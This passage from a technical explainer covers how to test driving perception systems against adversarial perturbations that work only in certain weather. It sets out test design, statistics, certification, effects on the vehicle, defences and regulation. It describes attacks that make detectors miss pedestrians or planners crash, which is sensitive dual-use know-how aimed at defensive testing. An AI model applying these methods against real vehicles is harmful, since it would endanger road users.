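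The tester also needs to divide the images by place into three groups: one to compute the perturbations, one to choose settings such as the weight β on protecting other contexts, and one for the final test. If the same street appears in the first and last groups, a perturbation that has overfitted to that street will look more general than it is. It is safest to put every image of a place, whatever the weather, in the same group. *ACDC* is already split this way, with no geographic overlap even between conditions.

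BDD100K has to be split more carefully, because its 100,000 videos come from just over 50,000 drives and a random split can separate two videos from the same drive. The GPS recordings that come with the videos could help a tester group them by drive.

### Computing the perturbations

For each context, the tester first minimises the average loss over that context alone to find the strongest attack there, even if it also works elsewhere. The tester then searches for exclusive perturbations by adding the term that protects other contexts and trying several values of β.

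The universal perturbation comes from an equal mixture of contexts. To keep the comparison fair, every search uses the same ε or patch area and the same number of images, steps and random restarts. The test also needs several random control patterns, because a single one may work unusually well or badly by chance.

In a simulated test, the perturbation also has to enter at the right stage. The fog model in *FogDrive* calculates each pixel as

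I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = e^(−kd)

J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the fog's brightness, d is the distance to the object, and k is larger in denser fog. A printed pattern belongs in J, so the fog fades it, but a digital perturbation must be added to I at full strength.

A tester who pasted the pattern onto the finished foggy image would greatly overestimate the strength of a physical attack, because real fog would reduce the pattern's contrast. In the dataset's densest fog, an object at 50 m keeps 5% of its contrast, so one at 25 m keeps about 22%. If the light and dark parts of a printed pattern differ by 0.40 in clear air, they differ by only 0.09 at 25 m in the densest fog and by 0.25 in the lightest.

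### A worked example

Suppose a tester is measuring how often a detector misses pedestrians and has 300 independent images for each of three weather conditions. The table shows invented results for the percentage of pedestrians missed. The three middle rows form the matrix of contextual perturbations.

| Pattern on the image | Tested in clear | Tested in rain | Tested in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 14 |
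| Random control | 6 | 13 | 24 |
| Optimised for clear | 46 | 45 | 52 |
| Optimised for rain | 10 | 30 | 39 |
| Optimised for snow | 9 | 18 | 69 |
| Universal | 45 | 47 | 53 |

The first row matters because weather causes many errors even without an attack. In *SHIFT*, a detector's mAP fell from 46.9% on a clear day to 41.3% in rain, 21.0% in fog and 15.4% at night. If the tester uses mAP instead of counting misses, the test sets should also be equal in size, because average precision tends to fall as a test set grows. For this reason, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) used 725 BDD100K images each for clear weather, rain and snow.

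To find the selectivity of the snow pattern, the tester subtracts the first row, which leaves 55 points in snow, 5 in clear weather and 10 in rain. The average outside snow is 7.5, so the selectivity is 47.5 points. The same calculation for the random pattern gives 6.5 points, because snow makes the detector easier to disturb. Optimisation therefore accounts for the remaining 41 points.

| Context | Selectivity of optimised pattern | Selectivity of random pattern | Difference, with 95% margin |
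|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4.5 | −5.5 | 10 ± 8 |
| Rain | 6.5 | −1 | 7.5 ± 8 |
| Snow | 47.5 | 6.5 | 41 ± 8 |

The snow pattern is clearly selective, while the result for rain could be chance. The margins are calculated as if the trials were independent. Using the same scenes in every weather condition would usually narrow the margins.

The rain column of the first table also suggests a mistake in the search. The detector misses 30% of pedestrians in rain with the pattern optimised for rain, but 47% with the universal pattern at the same budget. Unless the rain search also had to preserve detection in other conditions, it either stopped at a poor solution or overfitted its images. The tester should rerun the search from the universal pattern before drawing any conclusion about rain.

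The worst-context result is the highest miss rate that any pattern causes in any context. Here it is 69% of pedestrians missed in snow, which is 55 points above the rate without an attack and 45 points above the rate with the random control. The 69% measures the danger to pedestrians, and the two differences help explain its cause. Testing only the universal pattern would have given a worst result of 53%, and averaging across all weather conditions could have hidden the problem in snow.

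### How many trials are enough?

If a perturbation never succeeds in a test, its true success rate may still be above zero. The chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true rate. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, known as the 95% upper bound. For 300 trials,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If a perturbation fails on all n images tested, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3/n when n is large. BDD100K's validation set has only five foggy daytime images. A perturbation that failed on all five could still have a success rate of 45%, which is the exact limit for a sample that small.

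The number of trials grows quickly with the number of conditions. Four weathers, three light levels, three distances and four angles make 144 combinations. At 300 trials each, that is 43,200 trials for one perturbation. Testing seven cases (no pattern, a random control, four weather-specific patterns and a universal one) would need 302,400 trials.

With so many cells, some will look weak by chance. If the tester flags every cell where the optimised pattern does better than the control at the 5% significance level, about seven of the 144 cells would be false alarms even if the optimised pattern were no better anywhere. One solution is to test each cell at a stricter level, 5% divided by 144. For a perturbation that never succeeds, showing a success rate below 1% in all cells at once would then take 793 trials per cell instead of 300, or 114,192 in total. Repeating only the flagged cells on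 new images would take fewer trials. Seven false alarms would need about 2,100 more, and most likely none would recur.

All these figures assume independent trials, and consecutive video frames are far from independent. If a pattern hides a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably do so a tenth of a second later. When each drive contributes m frames and the results within a drive have a correlation of ρ, n frames are worth only about

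n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. Take 300 frames from 30 drives, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.8. They are worth about 37 independent trials, and the upper bound after zero successes rises from 1% to about 8%. *FogDrive* has roughly 20,000 frames in its test set, but they come from about 100 scenes. If a tester counts each scene once, the bound is 3%.

Becker and colleagues handled a similar problem with a method that would suit driving data. Their 85,800 test images were 52 versions each of 1,650 photographs. To estimate the uncertainty, they drew 1,650 photographs at random, allowing repeats and keeping all versions of a photograph together, and recalculated the result. They did this 2,000 times. A tester could resample whole drives in the same way. If there are no successes, however, every draw also contains none, and the uncertainty wrongly appears to be zero. In that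 case, the upper bound is a better measure, calculated with the number of drives instead of the number of frames.

### Searching the combinations

Testing one condition at a time would take fewer tests than testing every combination, but it could miss weaknesses that appear only when conditions combine. Becker and colleagues trained a small network to predict from one image how a detector's hits and false alarms would change with its confidence threshold. The network's average error was 0.045 for familiar kinds of image damage at new strengths and 0.080 for combinations of two kinds. The experiment included no attacks, but it suggests that results for snow and for darkness may not reliably predict results for snow at night.

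A full grid covers every combination of conditions and is practical mainly in simulation. Even there, the tester has to decide how narrow a set of conditions each perturbation should target. Computing a separate perturbation for each of the 144 cells and trying it in all 144 would take more than six million trials. It makes more sense to compute one perturbation for each type of weather and use the grid only for testing.

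Testing only a sample of the cells reduces the work further. Sixteen well-chosen cells are enough to include every pair of settings at least once, such as snow with dusk or rain with a steep angle, and require 4,800 trials at 300 per cell. Sixteen cells picked at random would miss snow at dusk about 23% of the time. Neither method is likely to find a weakness that needs one exact combination of weather, light, distance and angle, because 16 cells cover only 11% of the grid. The Latin hypercube sampling in *ALLUDE* balances individual settings in a similar way, which is better for estimating the average effect of weather than for finding one weak cell.

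To search for weak cells directly, a tester could use an adaptive search, running 20 trials in each of the 144 cells and then 300 new ones in the 15 that look worst, for a total of 7,380. The new trials must use new images, because the worst results in the first round are partly due to chance. Even if the true miss rate were 10% in every cell, one or two cells would show a rate of 30% or more in 20 trials.

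Adaptive search can also miss a real weakness. A pattern that succeeds 10% of the time in some cell has a 12% chance of never succeeding in the first 20 trials there. The method is therefore good for finding failures, but you need enough trials in every cell to claim that there are none.

### What a passed test cannot rule out

The upper bound of 1% applies only to the perturbation that the tester tried. With ε = 8/255, a perturbation can change each colour value by any of 17 amounts, including zero. The Cityscapes perturbations had about 1.6 million values, so the number of possible perturbations has nearly two million digits. Testing one of them on more images measures its success rate more precisely but gives no information about the rest.

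An optimiser searches this space far better than random guessing, but it can still miss the strongest attack, as the rain example showed. More restarts and different attack algorithms reduce the risk. A tester could also train a copy of the model with a deliberate weakness in snow and see whether the search finds it. If it doesn't, failing to find a weakness in the real model is little evidence that none exists. Finding the planted weakness would be only mildly reassuring, because natural ones may be harder to find.

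Certified methods approach the problem from the other side, by proving that no perturbation within the budget can succeed. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) defines worst-case robustness as the highest success rate that any single perturbation can reach over a set of images. If the set contains only snowy images, this is the success rate of the strongest contextual perturbation for snow:

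R*(S) = max P( F(x + δ) ≠ F(x) ), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and with x drawn from S

R* is at least as high as the success rate of any attack the tester finds, and no higher than the upper limit established by a proof.

One common method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel with the range of values it could take. The two-pixel model from the beginning outputs "pedestrian" if 3 × (pixel 1) − 4 × (pixel 2) is above zero, and the pixel values are 0.60 and 0.41. If an attack can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.02, pixel 1 is at least 0.58 and pixel 2 is at most 0.43. The score is then at least 0.02, so no such attack can stop the model from outputting "pedestrian". With ε = 0.03, the lowest possible score is −0.05, so the method can't prove that the output will stay the same.

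In a deep network, the method passes these ranges through one layer after another. They widen along the way because the method doesn't account for the same pixels affecting many ranges at once, so it fails to certify some images that are safe. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), finding the exact answer is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Verifiers either approximate the answer or use much more computation.

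Even image-by-image proofs can limit the share of images that any contextual perturbation affects. If a verifier certifies 90% of the snowy test images, no perturbation within the budget can change the output on more than 10% of them. If it certifies all 300 independent snowy images in a test, the 95% upper bound on the share of snowy images affected is again about 1%, but this time it holds for every perturbation within the budget.

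An image-by-image limit can be much higher than the true worst case, because a contextual perturbation has to be the same for every image. Suppose one snowy image is vulnerable only when a certain pixel gets brighter, and another only when that pixel gets darker. Neither can be certified alone, so the image-by-image limit is 100%. But a single perturbation can fool only one of the two, so the true worst case is 50%. Methods that consider several images together can use this to compute a tighter limit.

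Scale has been the main obstacle to proving that a driving system resists these perturbations. Assion and colleagues wrote in 2019 that provable methods could not yet handle segmentation or object detection, so they wanted large and varied collections of attacks instead. A small network that reads cropped road signs would be easier to start with, but a proof would still cover only the kind of change it describes. A proof for small pixel changes doesn't apply to a bright sticker, and a proof for simulated snow may not hold for real snow.

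## What would a failed test mean for the vehicle, and what could be done?

In the worked example, a pattern optimised for snow made a detector miss 69% of pedestrians in snowy images. Several other pieces of software operate between the detector and the brakes. Some can correct a missed detection and others can make it worse, so 69% is not the share of pedestrians a car would hit.

### From a missed detection to a collision

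A tracker links detections from one frame to the next, so it can keep following a pedestrian through a short gap. Suppose it drops an object after three consecutive frames without a detection. If a pattern hides the pedestrian in three frames out of ten, the detector's miss rate is 30% whichever frames those are, but the tracker would keep the pedestrian if they were frames 2, 5 and 8 and lose them if they were frames 4, 5 and 6. Snow persists from frame to frame, so a weakness specific to snow would probably cause long runs of misses, which do the most harm.

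Attacks can also target tracking. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes one attack that floods the software with false boxes until it runs too slowly to react. This attack caused crashes in 95% of trials.

Sensor fusion, which combines cameras with LiDAR or radar, offers a second chance to find the pedestrian. In the worked example, the camera missed 9% of pedestrians in clear weather and 69% in snow with the snow pattern. Suppose LiDAR misses 2% in clear weather and 20% in snow, the two sensors fail independently, and either one is enough to make the car brake. Both then miss 0.18% of pedestrians in clear weather and 13.8% in snow. The camera's miss rate is about 8 times as high in snow, but the combined miss rate is 77 times as high. (The LiDAR figures are invented.)

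An attacker may also fool the camera and the LiDAR at once. In one study in the taxonomy, researchers 3D-printed a traffic cone that neither the camera software nor the LiDAR software detected, and the car drove into it. Roughly half of the taxonomy's 21 studies cover systems that fuse different sensors, and nearly all the attacks on those systems required access to the model's internals.

Whether the error matters then depends on the planner. Failing to detect a pedestrian is harmless if the car's path doesn't cross theirs, but detecting one who isn't there can make the car brake unnecessarily. At the last stage, control, a single bad command may have little effect, because at 50 km/h and 20 frames a second the car moves only 0.7 m before the next image arrives. An end-to-end system, in which one network turns images directly into steering or a path, has fewer separate stages at which to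 catch a mistake.

### Why errors on single images are weak evidence

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues started from 9,748 papers published between 2017 and January 2024, read 50 in full and kept 21. They excluded studies that tested attacks only on a dataset, and studies that attacked real systems but reported only the model's mistakes, not what the vehicle did next. Most of the 21 studies used simulators, and only one reported collisions with pedestrians.

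In these studies, the type of model error usually determined how the vehicle failed. Wrong steering angles made vehicles leave their lane, while missed or false detections led to collisions and sudden changes of speed. Some attackers chose an error that would produce a particular failure. Others caused any error they could and observed what happened, which is easier but does not guarantee that the vehicle will fail.

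One of the 21 studies examined why attacks that hide objects from a detector often leave the vehicle's behaviour unchanged. It attributed this to attackers ignoring the vehicle's physical properties, such as how hard it can brake, how fast it can steer and where its cameras sit. An attack designed around those properties raised the success rate by about 70%. The taxonomy found little other research on why some model errors don't change what the vehicle does, although such research would help defenders most. In the tests on commercial cars, most published attacks also had no effect.

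Errors on single images can also understate the danger. The camouflage that made a parked vehicle seem to move shifted its detected position by only about half a metre over three frames, yet the planner braked hard in more than half of cases. It is therefore worth testing the whole vehicle in snow whether the miss rate there is high or low.

### Tests that measure steering and speed

*UniAda*, a 2024 journal article that appeared as a preprint in 2026, measured errors in steering and speed rather than in labels. For each driving video, the team computed one faint perturbation meant to make the model steer right and accelerate in every frame. The method sums a steering loss and an acceleration loss, giving more weight during the search to whichever is lagging.

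| Model | Videos | Mean steering error | Mean speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 7 simulated | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h |
| CILR | 7 simulated | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | 7 real | 3.5° | 11.0 km/h |

Balancing had different effects on the two models. With equal weights, the steering and speed errors on CILRS were 22.2° and 21.9 km/h, so balancing mainly increased the steering error. On MotionTransformer they were 3.1° and 1.1 km/h, so nearly all the increase was in the speed error. MotionTransformer was also harder to steer off course. Only 33.5% of its images had steering errors above 3.5°, compared with 96.3% on CILRS. This may be because MotionTransformer also receives a map of movement between frames, which the attack did not change.

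These errors are large, but the team measured them on recorded images rather than in a moving car, so a wrong turn in one frame did not change the view in the next. On a road, the car would drift towards the kerb, and its camera would capture scenes that the perturbation was not computed for. This might weaken the attack or make the error grow. The team also tested each perturbation on the same 15 to 66 images used to compute it, and did not compare it with a random pattern.

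The simulated videos differ in weather and light, but the paper doesn't compare results by condition. Grouping its figures that way gives an average steering error on CILRS of 33.8° for two videos at wet noon and 22.3° for two at clear noon. This 11.5° gap isn't evidence that wet roads help the attack, because the two wet videos differ from each other by 16.3° and show different traffic situations.

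### Tests that measure collisions

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four recent planners that choose from a fixed list of possible paths. A network scores each path based on the camera images, and the car takes the path with the highest score, with no separate check to reject it if it is dangerous.

The attack exploits small differences between scores. Suppose a safe path scores 2.0 and an unsafe one 1.7. A perturbation that lowers the first score by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2 makes the car choose the unsafe path. If a perturbation can move any score by at most s, it can reverse a lead of m only if 2s is greater than m. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, as the paper claims it is, because a perturbation may be unable to move both scores by the full s in the required directions. As with classifiers, snow could narrow the lead enough for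 the same perturbation to succeed only in snow, but nobody has tested this.

The objective rewarded driving fast and straight ahead, swerving towards the edge of the road, and braking abruptly. With ε = 8/255 on the front camera and a new perturbation for each image, the four planners collided in 25.8% to 50.7% of scenes, compared with 1.0% to 11.3% without an attack. The paper's conclusion gives the upper figure as 60.4%, but that is the rate at which one planner left the road.

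For contextual scope, a further experiment with one fixed perturbation is more relevant. The table gives collision rates on a smaller set of drives.

| Planner | No attack (%) | One fixed perturbation (%) | New perturbation for each image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.9 | 34.7 | 44.3 |
| GTRS-DP | 14.7 | 44.7 | 54.1 |
| GTRS-Aug | 13.8 | 36.0 | 44.6 |
| GTRS-Dense | 11.1 | 15.2 | 37.3 |

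On three of the four planners, the fixed perturbation caused more than two-thirds as many additional collisions as the individual perturbations did. Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated a patch on the back of a nearby vehicle, this time with a random control.

| Planner | No patch (%) | Random patch (%) | Optimised patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13.6 |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
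| GTRS-Aug | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

The optimised patch clearly did more harm than the random one on DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Aug, but only slightly more on the other two models. These collision rates are much more informative than the paper's success rates, which count any drop in driving score as a success. The random patches succeeded 42% to 55% of the time by that measure, although they hardly changed the collision rates.

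The benchmark uses real camera recordings from Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and simulates the car following the planner's chosen path while other road users keep to their recorded routes. The planner chooses a path once per scene and cannot correct it when the next image arrives, so the collision rates may be too high for a car that replans many times a second. The team also tested each patch on the same scenes used to optimise it, and doesn't report results separately by weather or lighting. Perturbations hardly transferred between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners.

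### How bad weather could change the consequences

According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, studies of how driving systems fail in bad weather do not include adversarial attacks. The following is therefore a calculation rather than a measurement.

A car travelling at speed v needs a braking distance of about v²/(2μg), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the tyres' grip. We assume that μ is 0.7 on a dry road and 0.2 on snow. The last column shows how long the car could fail to detect a pedestrian standing ahead and still stop in time, ignoring the system's reaction time.

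| Road | Pedestrian visible from | Speed | Braking distance | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 60 m | 50 km/h | 14 m | 3.3 s |
| Snowy | 60 m | 50 km/h | 49 m | 0.8 s |
| Snowy | 60 m | 27 km/h | 14 m | 6.1 s |
| Snowy, heavy snowfall | 30 m | 27 km/h | 14 m | 2.1 s |

At 50 km/h, a pattern that hides the pedestrian for one second causes a collision on the snowy road but not on the dry one. Slowing to 27 km/h more than makes up for the loss of grip, and any collision would have less than a third of the energy. The danger of a weakness in snow therefore depends heavily on whether the car slows down. If the planner sets the car's speed by the obstacles it detects rather than by the state of the road, an attack that hides obstacles could also keep the car from slowing down.

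Snow or rain can also weaken the sensors that should compensate for the camera. In the LiDAR spoofing experiments, checks that could otherwise expose a false car failed on a wet road. The earlier fusion calculation treated sensor failures as independent, but heavy snowfall can affect both sensors at once, so the true combined miss rate could be higher. False detections would be more dangerous on a slippery road, because a following car has less chance of stopping in time when the car in front brakes unnecessarily.

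### Training against one perturbation per class

Adversarial training is the most direct remedy. The developer adds perturbations to the training images and trains the network to give the correct output anyway. For perturbations that must work on many images, the version that needs the least computation keeps one universal perturbation throughout training. After each batch of images, the computer changes the perturbation to raise the loss and changes the network's weights to lower it. Both updates use the same gradient calculation, so this takes little more computation than ordinary training.

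*Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* improved on this by using a separate perturbation for each class and adding it only to training images of that class. A single universal perturbation doesn't harm all classes equally. On CIFAR-10, for example, it lowered accuracy on every class except birds. A network trained against one such perturbation may therefore get little practice on some classes. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. "Individual" means training against a new perturbation for each image.

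| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, attacked (%) | CIFAR-100, clean (%) | CIFAR-100, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 20.9 | 76.5 | 6.6 |
| Individual | 83.8 | 82.6 | 56.2 | 54.7 |
| One universal perturbation | 93.7 | 88.5 | 69.7 | 66.8 |
| One perturbation per class | 93.6 | 93.0 | 70.3 | 68.2 |

On CIFAR-10, class-wise training nearly eliminated the effect of the attack and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.3 points. On CIFAR-100, it lowered clean accuracy by 6.2 points and had only a small advantage over using a single universal perturbation. On ten ImageNet classes, a larger network lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy, but its accuracy under attack rose from 49.6% to 90.4%.

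These tests used an ordinary universal perturbation. The team didn't test the trained networks against perturbations made for a single class, which they considered impractical because an attacker doesn't know an image's class in advance. That objection would not apply to weather, since an attacker can see whether it is snowing.

### What a context-wise version would require

A context-wise version would keep one perturbation δ_c for each context c, such as clear weather, rain and snow. With θ for the network's weights and S_c for the images from context c, the objective would be

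minimise over θ: Σ_c w_c · max E[ L(F_θ(x + δ_c), y) ], with x drawn from S_c and each ‖δ_c‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximum finds the most harmful perturbation for each context, and the weights w_c keep rare weather from counting too little. Nobody appears to have tested this on driving images, and results from classes may not carry over.

Training images for a classifier come with class labels, but their weather labels are often missing or wrong. Foggy images are also scarce, so a perturbation computed from them could overfit, and the network might learn to resist that perturbation but not a new one.

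Class-wise training may work well because the perturbations for different classes push the network in different directions. If the strongest perturbations for snow, rain and sunshine are nearly the same, keeping all three would add little. The developer could instead train against exclusive perturbations, which must exploit something specific to each context. It would also make sense to apply the snow perturbation to some clear images, because a printed pattern stays in place when the weather changes.

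The developer should then test the finished network against newly computed perturbations in every context. Otherwise the test would show only that the network resists the perturbations it has already seen. The developer would also need to measure clean accuracy separately in each kind of weather, since it could fall by one point on average but by much more in fog.

### More data, and repairing the image

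Collecting more snowy images is simpler. It should reduce the errors that snow causes by itself, which affected 14% of pedestrians in the worked example. It might do much less to reduce the further 45 percentage points of errors caused by optimisation. In the early experiments with handwritten digits, training on random noise hardly helped against adversarial changes, and ordinary snowy photographs are no more adversarial than noise. Collecting images is also slow and expensive, and the extra images may make the network worse in other weather if the developer doesn't keep the training set balanced.

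Another option is to repair the image before recognition. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes SafeSign, a repair system designed to counter attacks that project light or shadow onto road signs. One network produces harmful patterns for selected parts of a sign, and a second learns to remove them. The second network receives several images of the sign and learns how much weight to give each image and colour channel. Training rewards repairs that lead the sign recogniser to output the correct label.

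In a preliminary test, the generated patterns lowered a recogniser's accuracy from 98.5% by an average of 41.5%, and repair restored it to 97.2%. The paper reports that accuracy improved by an average of 54.8% across four published types of light attack and three recognisers.

Cao and colleagues emphasise that the carmaker doesn't have to retrain the recogniser, but the repair network learned from one recogniser's output and may work less well with another. It was trained on random pictures of the same type of sign rather than successive views from one approaching car, so combining views may help less on a road, where the same false pattern could appear in every frame. The training varied brightness, contrast and angle but did not include rain or snow. SafeSign also needs another program to find the sign first, so it can't help if the attack prevents that program from finding it.

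A repair network also gives attackers a new target, as the attacks on rain removal showed. It could turn a dirty or damaged sign into a convincing image of the wrong sign.

*Off the Rails* tested three simpler ways of cleaning the images, with limited success. Smoothing reduced DiffusionDrive's collision rate under attack from 44.3% to 27.2%, but none of the three methods lowered the rate for GTRS-Dense, and adding random noise raised it from 37.3% to 41.2%.

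### Checking the path, adding sensors and limiting operation

Bouzidi and colleagues suggest, but did not build, a safety filter between the planner and the controls. It would use fixed geometric rules to reject any path that leaves the road or passes through an obstacle. The filter would need a reliable map of the surroundings, and if that map comes from the same cameras, the attack may remove the pedestrian from it too.

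LiDAR or radar could supply an independent map, but would require extra hardware and computation. Independence matters more than the number of sensors, because a second camera running the same network could share the first one's weakness in snow. A different type of sensor might also fail in the same weather, though for a different reason. Hardware can also block a particular attack, as the polarising filters did with retroreflective patches, but it doesn't protect against attacks in general.

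The last option is to restrict operation. If a system fails its test in snow, the developer can lower its maximum speed there or remove snow from its operational design domain, in which case the car can't drive itself on snowy days. Restricting operation requires no new defence, and it also covers attacks that the tester never found.

A restriction also depends on the car recognising the condition. Snow can start halfway through a journey, and the system must then stop safely or hand over to a driver who may not be ready. A dangerous condition may also have no clear boundary. The retroreflective patches on a speed-limit sign kept working well into daylight, so a ban on night driving would not have prevented that attack. Lowering the speed gradually as visibility and grip get worse avoids some of these problems, because the car doesn't have to decide whether a light flurry counts as snow.

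### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official permission to sell a model of vehicle. The European Union has applied it to new types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Manufacturers must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, take suitable measures and test whether they work. After approval, they must keep monitoring for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

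An annex to the regulation lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. One is manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, such as using a magnet to disturb a sensor on the gearbox. A pattern that misleads a camera could reasonably count as the same kind of threat. However, the regulation as adopted in 2021 does not mention adversarial perturbations or require test results for separate driving conditions, and it leaves the choice of tests to the manufacturer and the approval authority.

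ISO 21448, a voluntary standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. Developers who follow it identify the conditions, including weather, that could trigger such a hazard, test the known ones and search for others. The standard doesn't cover cybersecurity threats.

ISO 21448 covers a detector that misses pedestrians in snow, and Regulation 155 covers an attack on the detector, but neither explicitly calls for testing whether an attack works only in snow. ANSI/UL 4600 on autonomous products and ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles come closer. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues note that both standards stress the link between a model's errors and failures of the whole system, and the need to understand which kinds of input matter for safety. A manufacturer could already include adversarial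 tests for specific driving conditions in its Regulation 155 risk assessment, using the trigger conditions it has identified under ISO 21448.
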